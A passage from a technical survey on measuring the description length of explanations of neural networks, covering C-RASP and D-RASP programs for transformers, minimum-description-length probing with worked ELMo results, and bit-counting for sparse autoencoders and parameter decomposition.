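By 2026 it was clear that the existence of a program is too coarse a test of whether transformers will generalize to longer inputs. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider strings with an even number of a's, up to a maximum of 2k. C-RASP can express this for any k by listing the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), which makes 51 cases when the maximum is 100. Checking for more than 100 a's takes one comparison, with 7 bits to write the number 100. Both tasks have C-RASP programs, but transformers generalized almost perfectly on the counting task and failed on the parity task at moderate values of k. Zetzsche and colleagues also proved, for two fragments of C-RASP, that a training sample exponential in the length of the program is enough for length generalization. This is an upper bound on the sample needed,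 so it is consistent with the parity failures but does not prove they were inevitable.

Two languages that can express exactly the same things are not necessarily interchangeable. For example, C-RASP₊ is as expressive as a logic that can refer to earlier positions but not count them. To specify a string of 1,000 a's, the logic needs 1,000 nested conditions, which would suggest a transformer with 1,000 layers. C-RASP₊ counts the a's and suggests one layer, which experiments find is enough.

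A short C-RASP explanation that matches a network on every string tested can still differ from it on longer strings. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) asked how long the test strings must be to tell apart any two C-RASP programs below a given size. They proved that no algorithm can compute an upper limit on this length, even for programs that nest their counting only two levels deep. For C-RASP₊, which matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, a limit can be computed, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

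All this work connects tasks with programs but does not show that a trained network runs the program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as programs in a dialect called D-RASP, then removed every part that had little effect on the output. The programs for one-layer and four-layer transformers that find the most frequent character in a string started at 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both shrank to three. The researchers counted a program as successful if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded with the length-generalizing models for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages on which transformers generalized. They failed on the three algorithmic tasks and three formal languages where the transformers did not generalize.

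This is good evidence that some transformers run short programs, but lines of D-RASP vary in how many bits they take. A line can refer to a standard operation, such as "select the positions whose symbol equals this one", or contain an arbitrary matrix. With 50 symbols, a matrix relating every symbol to every other has 2,500 entries, or 20,000 bits at 8 bits each, so a three-line program could take tens of bits or tens of thousands. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace such matrices with standard operations or sparse whole-number matrices where they can, but their program for sorting keeps a selection matrix that is not in the library.

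### Using the network or the reader to set the lengths

Another option is to derive code lengths from the network's own architecture, by giving shorter codewords to functions that are more probable under random weights. This avoids having to choose a list of primitives. Suppose each weight can take F different values and every setting of the weights is equally likely. If fixing B of the weights at particular values is enough to make the network compute a function, whatever the other weights are, then at least a fraction F^(−B) of all settings compute that function. Its codeword then needs at most B log₂ F bits.

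Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, use this idea to estimate how much training data a transformer needs. They analyse a learner that draws weights at random until the network fits the training data. If a small transformer can compute a function, many different weight settings of a large one can compute it too, so this learner is likely to find it. For a transformer with four layers of width 256 learning a function that one layer of width 16 could compute, the main term is 262,144 in the usual bound, which counts the large network's weights, and about 20,700 in theirs. Both figures leave out constant factors and a term for the size of the alphabet.

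Real training does not draw weights at random, and for a large network nobody can measure what fraction of weight settings compute a given function. The method also assigns one code length to each function, so a network that stores sums gets the same length as one that carries digits if both compute the same function. The method can help estimate which functions a network is likely to learn, but it does not provide a language for describing how the network computes them.

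Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead define an explanation's description length relative to a background theory, meaning what is already known. "It adds by using sines and cosines" is short for someone who knows trigonometry but very long for someone who has to learn it first. This definition makes sense because explanations are meant to help somebody understand. But readers differ, and a specialist may have a single word for the entire task, such as "parity", which brings back the one-symbol problem.

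Description length differs from parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation, and different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. Counting lines of D-RASP is closer to measuring parsimony, since a simple comparison and a matrix of 2,500 numbers each count as one line.

### Working rules for fixing a language

The investigator should fix the language before looking at the network, since short descriptions are guaranteed to be rare only in a language chosen beforehand. Someone who tries several languages and reports the best can correct for this by adding the bits needed to identify that language to the description length. Identifying one of 1,000 languages takes about 10 bits, provided the list was fixed in advance. But fixing the language before looking at the network isn't enough, because an investigator who already knows that the network adds modulo 113 could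 choose a language with a symbol for that operation without having seen a single weight.

Counting every added primitive toward the description length solves most of that problem. A new symbol has to be defined in terms of the existing ones, and it also enlarges the alphabet. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff point out that a program's length should be its number of symbols multiplied by the logarithm of the alphabet's size, since otherwise a bigger alphabet makes every program look shorter.

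Parity provides a test of this rule. With AND, OR and an optional NOT on each input, there are eight kinds of gate, so specifying the kind takes 3 bits per gate. Identifying the two signals each gate reads takes another 6 bits per signal, which brings the 45-gate circuit to 675 bits. Defining XOR from three of these gates takes 21 bits. There are then nine kinds of gate, at 3.17 bits each, but the circuit needs only 15 gates and 5 bits to identify each signal. It takes about 198 bits, or 219 with the definition, so adding XOR shortens the description by about 456 bits. In a 100-gate circuit that never uses XOR, adding it would lengthen the description by about 38 bits. The symbol T for the whole modular addition table would need an 87,000-bit definition, so it saves nothing either.

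The lookup table and the explanation should be written in the same language, and the table should take the shortest form that language allows. The table for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits in compact form, but about 309,000 as comma-separated text at 8 bits per character. Comparing the text version with a tightly coded explanation would exaggerate the compression by a factor of 3.5. If the language can unpack one large number into a list of answers, the table should use that method, and its length should include the unpacking instructions.

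Differences and growth are safer to compare than totals or ratios. The carrying procedure for numbers below 100 took 2,440 bits and its table about 76,000. If a change of language added 1,000 bits to both, the ratio would rise from 3.2% to 4.5%, but the difference would stay at about 73,600 bits. The two lengths may change by different amounts, but for shortest descriptions in universal languages, their difference can change by at most the combined length of the two translators. The same limit applies to growth. When the range widens to numbers below 1,000, the table gains about 11 million bits, far more than a change of language could add if the translators are a few thousand bits long.

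Small amounts of growth are less reliable. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes that the invariance theorem gives no information about how the gap between two languages' measurements changes along the way, particularly at the beginning. The carrying procedure grew by 7 bits over this range, and it might grow by several hundred in another universal language. Both figures are tiny beside 11 million, but neither shows the exact shape of the growth curve. In restricted languages, even the large-scale shape can change, as it did for parity.

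It helps to report the explanation's length in two languages, one that mirrors the network's architecture and one that is general-purpose. If the explanation is short in both, the result probably doesn't depend on a convenient choice of primitives. A disagreement is also informative. Parity has a short Python program but no C-RASP program, which suggests that its rule is simple but doesn't suit a transformer. The two languages must differ in what they can express concisely. A list of conjunctions and an AND/OR formula would both be long for parity, because neither language has XOR or can reuse an intermediate result.

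These rules still leave some arbitrariness, because someone has to choose the primitives that definitions start from, and those primitives aren't counted in the description length. ARC's difficulty with reference classes is a version of this problem, and so was Kolmogorov's doubt in 1965. A 50-bit difference between two explanations is too small to decide between them, since switching from one reasonable universal language to another could reverse it. A short explanation that is several million bits shorter than a language model's addition table would still be shorter after the switch. But a length in a restricted language means little unless the investigator also names the language, because no fixed number of bits limits how much the length could differ in another language.

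## Minimum-description-length probing, step by step

Minimum-description-length (MDL) probing is a more modest measurement that an investigator can make before finding a mechanism. It needs only a list of labels and the network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally for each input. The investigator chooses a property, such as whether a word is a noun or whether an addition involves a carry, and trains a small classifier called a probe to predict it from the activations. MDL probing counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The type of probe and its training procedure take the place of the reference language used to write down a mechanism.

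### Why accuracy is not enough

Researchers used to judge probes mainly by their accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that accuracy can be misleading. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the parts of speech of English words, using 45 tags. They also built a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

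A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, did nearly the same on the real tags, at 97.2%, but reached only 71.2% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two accuracies selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one.

They remedied this by adjusting the probe until it became selective. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but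 less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

### Two ways to pay for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels. The sender and receiver both have the activations x₁ … xₙ, so the sender only needs to convey the labels y₁ … yₙ. With K possible labels, listing them directly takes n log₂ K bits. A trained probe p that predicts well reduces this to −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), but the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the sender has to convey that as well. Voita and Titov did this with two codes.

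The variational code is a form of two-part code that includes the probe's weights. Writing every weight to full precision would be wasteful, because many can change without affecting the predictions. The sender and receiver therefore agree beforehand on a probability distribution α over the weights. Training then produces another distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that need precise values and broad for the rest. The codelength is

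L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} [ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

The total description length is the KL divergence of β from α, which is the number of bits needed for the weights, plus the average number of bits needed for the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β. Training minimises this total. Suppose α is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A weight centred on 0.5 takes about 6.1 bits if its standard deviation has to be 0.01, but only 0.6 bits if a standard deviation of 0.5 is enough. A weight that keeps the distribution α takes no bits. The training method that Voita and Titov used also removes unneeded neurons, so it shows how large a probe is needed to predict the labels.

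The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels as a plain list. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue until the labels run out:

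L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_{θᵢ}(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where θᵢ are the weights learned from the first tᵢ labels. The first of Voita and Titov's 11 blocks held 0.1% of the data. Each later block roughly doubled the total sent so far, which reached 3.2% after six blocks, 6.25% after seven and 50% after ten. The last block therefore contains half of all the labels, and the sender encodes it with a probe trained on the other half.

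A made-up example with 1,600 items and four possible labels shows how the count works. One set of labels follows a simple pattern in the activations, and the other is largely arbitrary, so the probe learns it slowly.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Regular labels, bits each | Block total | Arbitrary labels, bits each | Block total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
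| 101–200 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.75 | 175 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 1 | 400 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.125 | 100 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Total | | | 600 | | 1,475 |

The plain list takes 3,200 bits in both cases, so the online code is 5.3 times shorter for the regular labels and 2.2 times shorter for the arbitrary ones. If a final probe trained on all 1,600 labels fits either set at 0.1 bits per label, or 160 bits in all, accuracy on these labels might not separate the two cases. Subtracting the 160 bits from each online code leaves 440 and 1,315 bits, which Voita and Titov interpret as the length of the model's description.

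Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier argued informally in 2018 that an online code contains the description of the model. A bound that Yang and colleagues proved in 2026 formally supports this idea. In the bound, the model's description length depends on how likely the training procedure is to produce the probe's weights, so it reflects both the probe and its training.

The online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times. The variational code requires a different kind of probe and a different training objective, but it also produces a pruned probe that the investigator can inspect.

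### Parts of speech in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The training data contained 950,028 words, so a plain list of their tags takes about 5.2 million bits. In the results below, a kilobit is 1,024 bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, real / random (kilobits) | Online code, real / random (kilobits) |
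|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the online code is more than five times as long for the random tags (about 0.56 bits per word) as for the real ones (about 0.10). The pruned probe for the random tags is also larger, with 272 and 260 units left in its hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for the real tags.

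Layer 0 gives each word the same activations in every sentence. These identify the word and therefore its random tag, but not always its real tag, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. Accuracy is therefore higher on the random tags than on the real ones. Under both codes, the random tags still take more bits, as expected, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7.

Someone who can see the words can describe the random tags simply, with a lookup table that lists one tag per word. For a vocabulary of 40,000 words, the table would take at most 215 kilobits. The online code at layer 1 is more than twice that long, because the probe also has to learn to recognise each word from activations that mix in its context. So the codelength depends on how the labels relate to the activations, and can be much longer than the shortest description of the labels.

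Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probe sizes. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten, but both codes were always shorter for the real tags. Codelength also depended less on the random starting weights than accuracy did. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed and lower accuracy with another, while the codelengths for the two layers remained clearly different.

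Using a larger dataset with 48 tags, they then compared ELMo with a version in which random matrices replaced all the trained weights above layer 0. At layer 1, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the randomised one, and the online codes took 192 and 294 kilobits. Both the online and variational codes were shorter for the trained network on nearly all of the seven language tasks. The exception was coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) at layer 2, where the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits against 65) but the variational code was slightly shorter for the randomised one (54.3 against 56.8).

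### Dataset size and surplus description length

The codelength also depends on the number of labels sent. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plotted a probe's loss, which is the average codelength of a new label, against the number of training examples. The online codelength is the area under this curve up to the size of the dataset. Which of two sets of activations has the shorter codelength can therefore change as the dataset grows.

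Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with parity. The label is the parity of a secret subset of d input bits. One representation contains only a noisy copy of the label, and the other contains the raw bits. Suppose d is 100 and the noisy label is wrong 10% of the time. With the noisy label, encoding the true label takes about 0.47 bits per example, however many examples there are. A learner that starts from the raw bits and solves linear equations needs 1 bit for each example that adds information about the subset. After 100 such examples, the subset is determined and the learner needs no more bits. The noisy label therefore gives the shorter code for up to 213 examples, after which the raw bits do.

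The same reversal occurred with ELMo. With 461 labelled examples, layer 0 had the shortest online code for parts of speech, but with 474,838 examples layer 1 did. To avoid this dependence, Whitney and colleagues proposed the surplus description length (SDL). The investigator sets a loss ε that counts as success, and adds up only the loss above it:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

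Here L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples. Once the loss reaches ε, further examples add nothing to the sum, provided more data doesn't make the probe worse. If the data run out first, the sum so far is a lower bound on the SDL. In the parity example with ε = 0, the raw bits have an SDL of 100 bits, exactly enough to identify one subset out of 2¹⁰⁰. The noisy label has an infinite SDL because it never allows perfect prediction.

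In the ELMo experiment, 461 examples were too few to reach a loss of 0.1 at any layer, so SDL gave only lower bounds. With the full dataset, the SDL of layer 2 was 2.6 times that of layer 1, although its online code was only 24% longer. Layer 0 still did not reach the target. SDL is the better measure for comparing datasets of different sizes, but it requires a sensible choice of the target loss ε. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as ε.

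*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that does not need a target. Excess description length (EDL) is the online codelength minus n times the finished model's average loss on new data. The researchers developed it to study how much language models learn from fine-tuning, but the calculation also works for a probe. If the finished probes in the worked example had an average loss of 0.1 bits per new label, their EDLs would be 440 and 1,315 bits.

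Donoway and colleagues show that EDL is zero on average when the labels are random and independent of each other. That result does not cover Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word is assigned a random tag and keeps it every time it appears. A probe that memorises a word's tag can use it the next time the word appears, so EDL can be large even though the tags follow no general rule. A high EDL therefore means the probe learned a lot that was useful on new data, which can include memorised word-tag pairs.

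Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object that these measures focus on the size of the probe, when the interesting question is how much a learner can extract from limited data. They start from the fact that a network computes its activations from the input sentence, so the activations can't contain any information about the labels that the sentence lacks. With unlimited data and a powerful enough probe, there would be no reason to probe the activations instead of the text.

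Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, compares two predictions by a learner that has seen N examples:

I(R → T | N examples) = H(T | N examples) − H(T | R, N examples).

T is the label, R is the activations, and each H is the learner's average cost in bits for a new label. The result starts at zero and can then fall below it, but for a suitable learner it approaches the true amount of shared information as N grows. When Pimentel and Cotterell probed for grammatical relations with very little data, predictions from the activations of BERT and similar language models were worse than predictions from label frequencies alone, because the probes overfitted.

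They also prove that codelength and SDL grow without limit as the data increase, at least when SDL uses the best possible loss as its target. More data determines the probe's weights more precisely, and each extra digit of precision adds bits. Setting ε somewhat above the best possible loss keeps SDL finite, because the sum stops growing once the probe's loss reaches ε. The two approaches are compatible because Bayesian mutual information gives a value for each amount of data, while SDL gives the total extra bits needed to reach a target loss.

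### The choice of probe and control

All of these measures depend on the probe. Across Voita and Titov's ten probe sizes, the online code at layer 1 ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits for the real tags and from 477 to 790 kilobits for the random tags. The code for the random tags was always longer, but the ratio varied from about 5 to almost 9. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence and suggest combining several probes, for instance by switching from one to another as the data grow. At a minimum, the investigator should fix the probe's architecture and training procedure in advance and use them for every layer, network and input range in the comparison.

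Control tasks have limits too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for a control task memorises a tag for each word and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. This makes control tasks quite unlike natural language tasks, where context can change the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still treats high selectivity, defined as in Hewitt and Liang, as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property.

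*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model for the tag. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. One possible reason for the high score on random tags is that the network's activations help by identifying the word, in which case the score doesn't come from the probe alone.

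A control therefore has to match any shortcut available in the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at that position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. These probes use a ranking score instead of codelength, but the same controls would work with either.

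### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly chosen the online code. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses MDL probing to study how language models encode gender. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to features of speech sounds in networks that learn word forms. Languages have different numbers of sounds, so the datasets differ in size, and the researchers compare them by dividing the length of the plain list by the online codelength. This corrects for the longer lists in larger datasets, but those datasets still give the probe more examples to learn from, which was Whitney and colleagues' objection.

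Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used the online code to judge explanations. A highlight explanation gives each word of a prompt a score for its influence on the model's answer. Their probe takes the five highest scores as input, instead of the network's activations, and predicts whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory. When the text contradicted the model's memorised knowledge, scores obtained by masking one word at a time typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about which source the model used, compared with about 9% for two other common methods. They measured these percentages with mutual information, and the codelengths showed similar trends.

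This use comes closer to measuring the description length of an explanation, because the labels describe the model's own behaviour. But the codelength counts only the bits needed to encode that behaviour for a receiver who already has the highlight scores. A full description length would also include the scores or a rule for producing them.

### What a short codelength is evidence of

A short codelength shows that this type of probe can quickly learn a regular relationship between the activations and the labels. It doesn't show that the network uses the property. In the randomised ELMo, the part-of-speech code was much shorter for layer 1 than for layer 0 (294 kilobits against 462), although the upper layers had not been trained to represent or use grammar.

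An investigator has to intervene on a model to test whether it uses the information a probe finds. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) does this for Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. It first measures how compactly a probe can encode information about frequencies, then applies LEACE, a method that changes the activations so that no linear probe can recover that information. If the forecasts get worse, that is evidence that the model was using the information.

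Codelength also does not identify the procedure that produced the activations. If one network adds by carrying digits and another stores sums, but both represent the final sum in the same easily read format, a probe for the sum gives the same short code for each. Probing for an intermediate result, such as the carry from the units column, is more informative because a network with stored sums does not need to compute it. But the probe might compute the carry itself. The carry is 1 exactly when the two units digits add up to at least 10, so any activations that make both digits easy to read also make the carry easy to predict. Running the same probe on the network's input layer and on a randomised copy of the network shows how much of the compression is possible without training.

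### Repeating the probe over wider ranges

MDL probing gives evidence about generality only if the investigator varies the range of inputs. The carry from the units column is convenient for this because it occurs in 45% of additions whether the numbers are below 100 or below 800. Without the activations, its label takes about 0.99 bits to encode in every such range, so differences in codelength between ranges don't come from how common the carry is.

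The investigator could train the same type of probe on equally large random samples of additions with numbers below 100, 200, 400 and 800, and calculate each probe's SDL using the same ε. If the network represents the carry in the same way across the whole range, the SDL should stay about the same. If it instead has a separate representation for each pair of hundred-wide bands, and the probe needs 50 surplus bits to learn each one, the SDL would rise from 50 bits to 200, 800 and 3,200 as the limit doubled. If the carry had no regular representation at all, the probe would have to memorise it for each pair of numbers, and would probably never reach ε on new pairs.

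A calculation by Donoway and colleagues suggests how much data this would take. A learner that has to see at least one example of each of n equally common rules needs about n ln n examples on average (the exact averages are 29 for 10 rules and 519 for 100). In the same analysis, a rule that applies to 1% of inputs and shortens the codelength of each by 1 bit lowers the average codelength by only 0.01 bits. Long chains of carries are rare in random additions, so the investigator should report their codelength separately.

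A stricter test is to train the probe on numbers below 100 and then use it, unchanged, to encode the labels for larger numbers. If the code length per label stays low, the same regularity extends to the new inputs. If it rises above 0.99 bits, the probe is doing worse than label frequencies alone. That might mean the network represents the carry differently for larger numbers, but a simple shift in all the activations could have the same effect. Training a new probe on the larger numbers would help tell these cases apart, since after a simple shift it should learn as quickly as the original did.

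Voita and Titov, Whitney and colleagues, and Pimentel and Cotterell all measured how results change as the number of examples grows. They drew every sample from the same kind of input, so their curves show how quickly a probe learns a regularity within one range of inputs, but not whether that regularity holds outside it.

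## Turning components, features and circuits into bits

An investigator can measure a probe's codelength without knowing how the network works. Once investigators have an explanation of the mechanism, they can measure the explanation itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: parsimony (the number of entities), conciseness (the description length) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program).

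Suppose one network stores every sum of two numbers below 100 in a single block of weights, while another works digit by digit, using three components that add pairs of digits, pass on the carry and assemble the answer. The stored table is more parsimonious, with one entity instead of three, but it takes about 76,000 bits to describe, compared with about 2,440 for the carrying procedure. Their Kolmogorov complexities are nearly the same, because a short program can print all the sums.

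A bare count of components can rank explanations in the wrong order, since one component may hold a simple rule or a whole table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that it is often unclear what counts as one entity. Description length ranks the rule and the table correctly, provided the investigator writes out the table entry by entry, as the network stores it.

### A price list

Most mechanistic explanations consist of components, numbers and connections, each of which takes some number of bits to specify. The right-hand column below is calculated assuming 1,024 components to choose from, 8 bits per number, and 768 numbers in each of the network's internal signals.

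| Part of the explanation | Price in bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naming one of D components | log₂ D | 10 |
| One number, at a precision of B bits | B | 8 |
| A connection between two of the D components, with its strength | 2 log₂ D + B | 28 |
| The contents of a component that is a list of m numbers | mB | 6,144 |
| The contents of a component that is an m × n matrix | mnB | 4.7 million |

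In an explanation with 20 components and 50 connections, naming the components takes 200 bits. Each connection can then refer to this list of 20 instead of all 1,024 components, so it takes 2 log₂ 20 + 8, or about 16.6 bits, and all 50 take about 830. The contents of the components take about 123,000 bits if each is a list of 768 numbers and about 94 million if each is a full matrix, but might take only a few hundred if each is an operation that the reference language already contains, such as "copy the previous symbol".

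The precision B should be the lowest that preserves the behaviour. An investigator can find it by rounding the numbers more and more coarsely, and keeping the last precision before the error exceeds the agreed allowance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component used on more inputs needs more bits per number, because its rounding error does damage more often. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a component used four times as often needs one extra bit for each of its numbers.

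An explanation needs some bits only once and others for every input. If the dictionary of components takes R bits, and each input needs c more bits to specify which components are active and how strongly, then n inputs take R + nc bits. A plain lookup table takes n log₂ M bits for M possible outputs. If c is greater than log₂ M, the explanation is therefore longer than the table for any number of inputs.

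### Sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this accounting to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and each is a direction in the space of activations. A sender transmits the dictionary once, and then, for each token, the active features and their strengths. If L₀ features are active out of D, the recurring cost is at most

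L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits per token.

Adding up the bits for each feature in this way assumes that a reader can understand each feature separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this independent additivity. If the assumption fails, an explanation might also have to describe how features interact, and 25,000 features form over 300 million pairs.

The main example is an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. Identifying each active feature takes log₂(25,000), or about 14.6 bits, and 7 bits are enough for its strength. This gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

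The other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible input, which is a lookup table for activations. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the autoencoder was built for sequences of 128 tokens, so D is 50,257¹²⁸ and naming an entry takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length as 13,993 bits per token, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds the 7 bits, giving about 2,006. With this correction, the lookup table's description is still longer than the ordinary dictionary's, but only by a factor of 1.4, and it is shorter than the direct list of activations.

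The number of bits needed to name an entry is a poor guide to what is wrong with such a dictionary. Those 1,999 bits are exactly what it takes to write out the 128 input tokens, so naming the entry just repeats the input. If the dictionary covered only the tokens in an actual dataset, say a billion of them, naming an entry would take just 30 bits, and the lookup table would easily beat the autoencoder on this measure. But its dictionary would have a billion entries of 5,376 bits each, so the total would be slightly more than sending the activations directly. A dictionary's length can be counted as a one-time addition only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the range of inputs.

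The ordinary dictionary passes this test. Its 25,000 features have 768 numbers each, which takes 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. It saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the direct list, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens, which is less text than a short novel.

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge a large caveat to that saving. The autoencoder's code is lossy, capturing 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are lossless apart from rounding. If the missing 7% is spread evenly, restoring it to the same precision takes about 5 bits for each of the 768 activations, which uses up nearly all of the saving. The full correction could be too large, because the network's outputs may not depend on everything that is missing, but the 1,405 bits still describe the activations only approximately.

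The autoencoder's features compress what happens inside one layer, so none of these numbers is the length of an explanation of GPT-2's answers. A lookup table of the model's top answers needs only 15.6 bits per input, about a ninetieth of what the autoencoder needs for each input. To explain the answers with the features, an investigator would need rules for working out the active features from the input, and the answer from the features. A reader with those rules would need no code for each input, so the length of the rules would replace the autoencoder's per-input bits.

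### Feature splitting and the width of the dictionary

The bit count is more useful for choosing between dictionaries. Researchers usually train autoencoders to keep few features active, which favors ever larger dictionaries of more specific features. Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a case with two properties, A and B, that may occur together. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or three features that never overlap, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature dictionary has fewer active features on average, because "both" takes one feature instead of two, but its descriptions aren't always shorter. If A and B each occur on 10% of tokens independently, an efficient code takes 938 bits per 1,000 tokens for two features and 954 for three. If they nearly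 always occur together, so that "both" covers 9% of tokens and each of the others 1%, two features still take 938 bits but three take 598. The third feature is then worthwhile because the combination is a real regularity in the data.

They also tested the principle on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of various widths to the same reconstruction error, rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits and calculated the number of bits needed to describe each image. The features in a wide dictionary resembled whole digits from the dataset. Few were active at once, but identifying them took many bits. A narrow dictionary had small fragments or dots as features, and many were active at once, so recording their strengths took many bits. The description was shortest at an intermediate width, where the features were pen strokes that several digits share.

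This result comes from one small dataset, and the researchers judged the features by eye. Still, the whole-digit features are close to the entries of a lookup table, and they scored worse on the bit count even though it left out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. They would have scored better on a count of active features.

### Splitting the weights into components

Features describe the results of a layer's computation, not the weights that perform it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits the weights into components. Each component is the size of the whole network but mostly close to zero. The components must add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

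Simplicity here means low rank. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so a 768 × 768 matrix of this kind needs 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices. Braun and colleagues derive their objective from a description length for each input,

sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank),

where C is the number of components and α is a price in bits for each unit of rank. If two rank-one pieces are always active together, listing them separately costs 2 log₂ C + 2α, and merging them saves log₂ C. With α at zero, everything merges and the "decomposition" is just the original network. With a very high α, every component has rank one. The choice of α therefore sets how finely the method divides the network.

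Rank and the number of active components do not change smoothly, so the training uses approximations to both. It estimates how much each component influences the output, keeps the most influential ones, and adjusts them to reproduce the network's output. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Lee Sharkey, one of the developers, told Filan that rank was a fairly reasonable measure of computational machinery, though the team was not fully happy with it.

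Filan also asked why the method counts the components active on each input rather than the total number of components. The method might use components 1, 3 and 5 for one input and 2, 4 and 6 for another, when three shared components would be enough. Sharkey agreed that the total should be small, and expected training on many inputs at once to favour sharing. The formula only weakly penalises a larger total, because doubling it adds one bit for each active component.

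Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose components they knew in advance. In a network that represents 40 input features in 10 internal dimensions, the recovered components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 is perfect) but were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of a second function. This mixing was more common when the computation was spread over two layers. The method also required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

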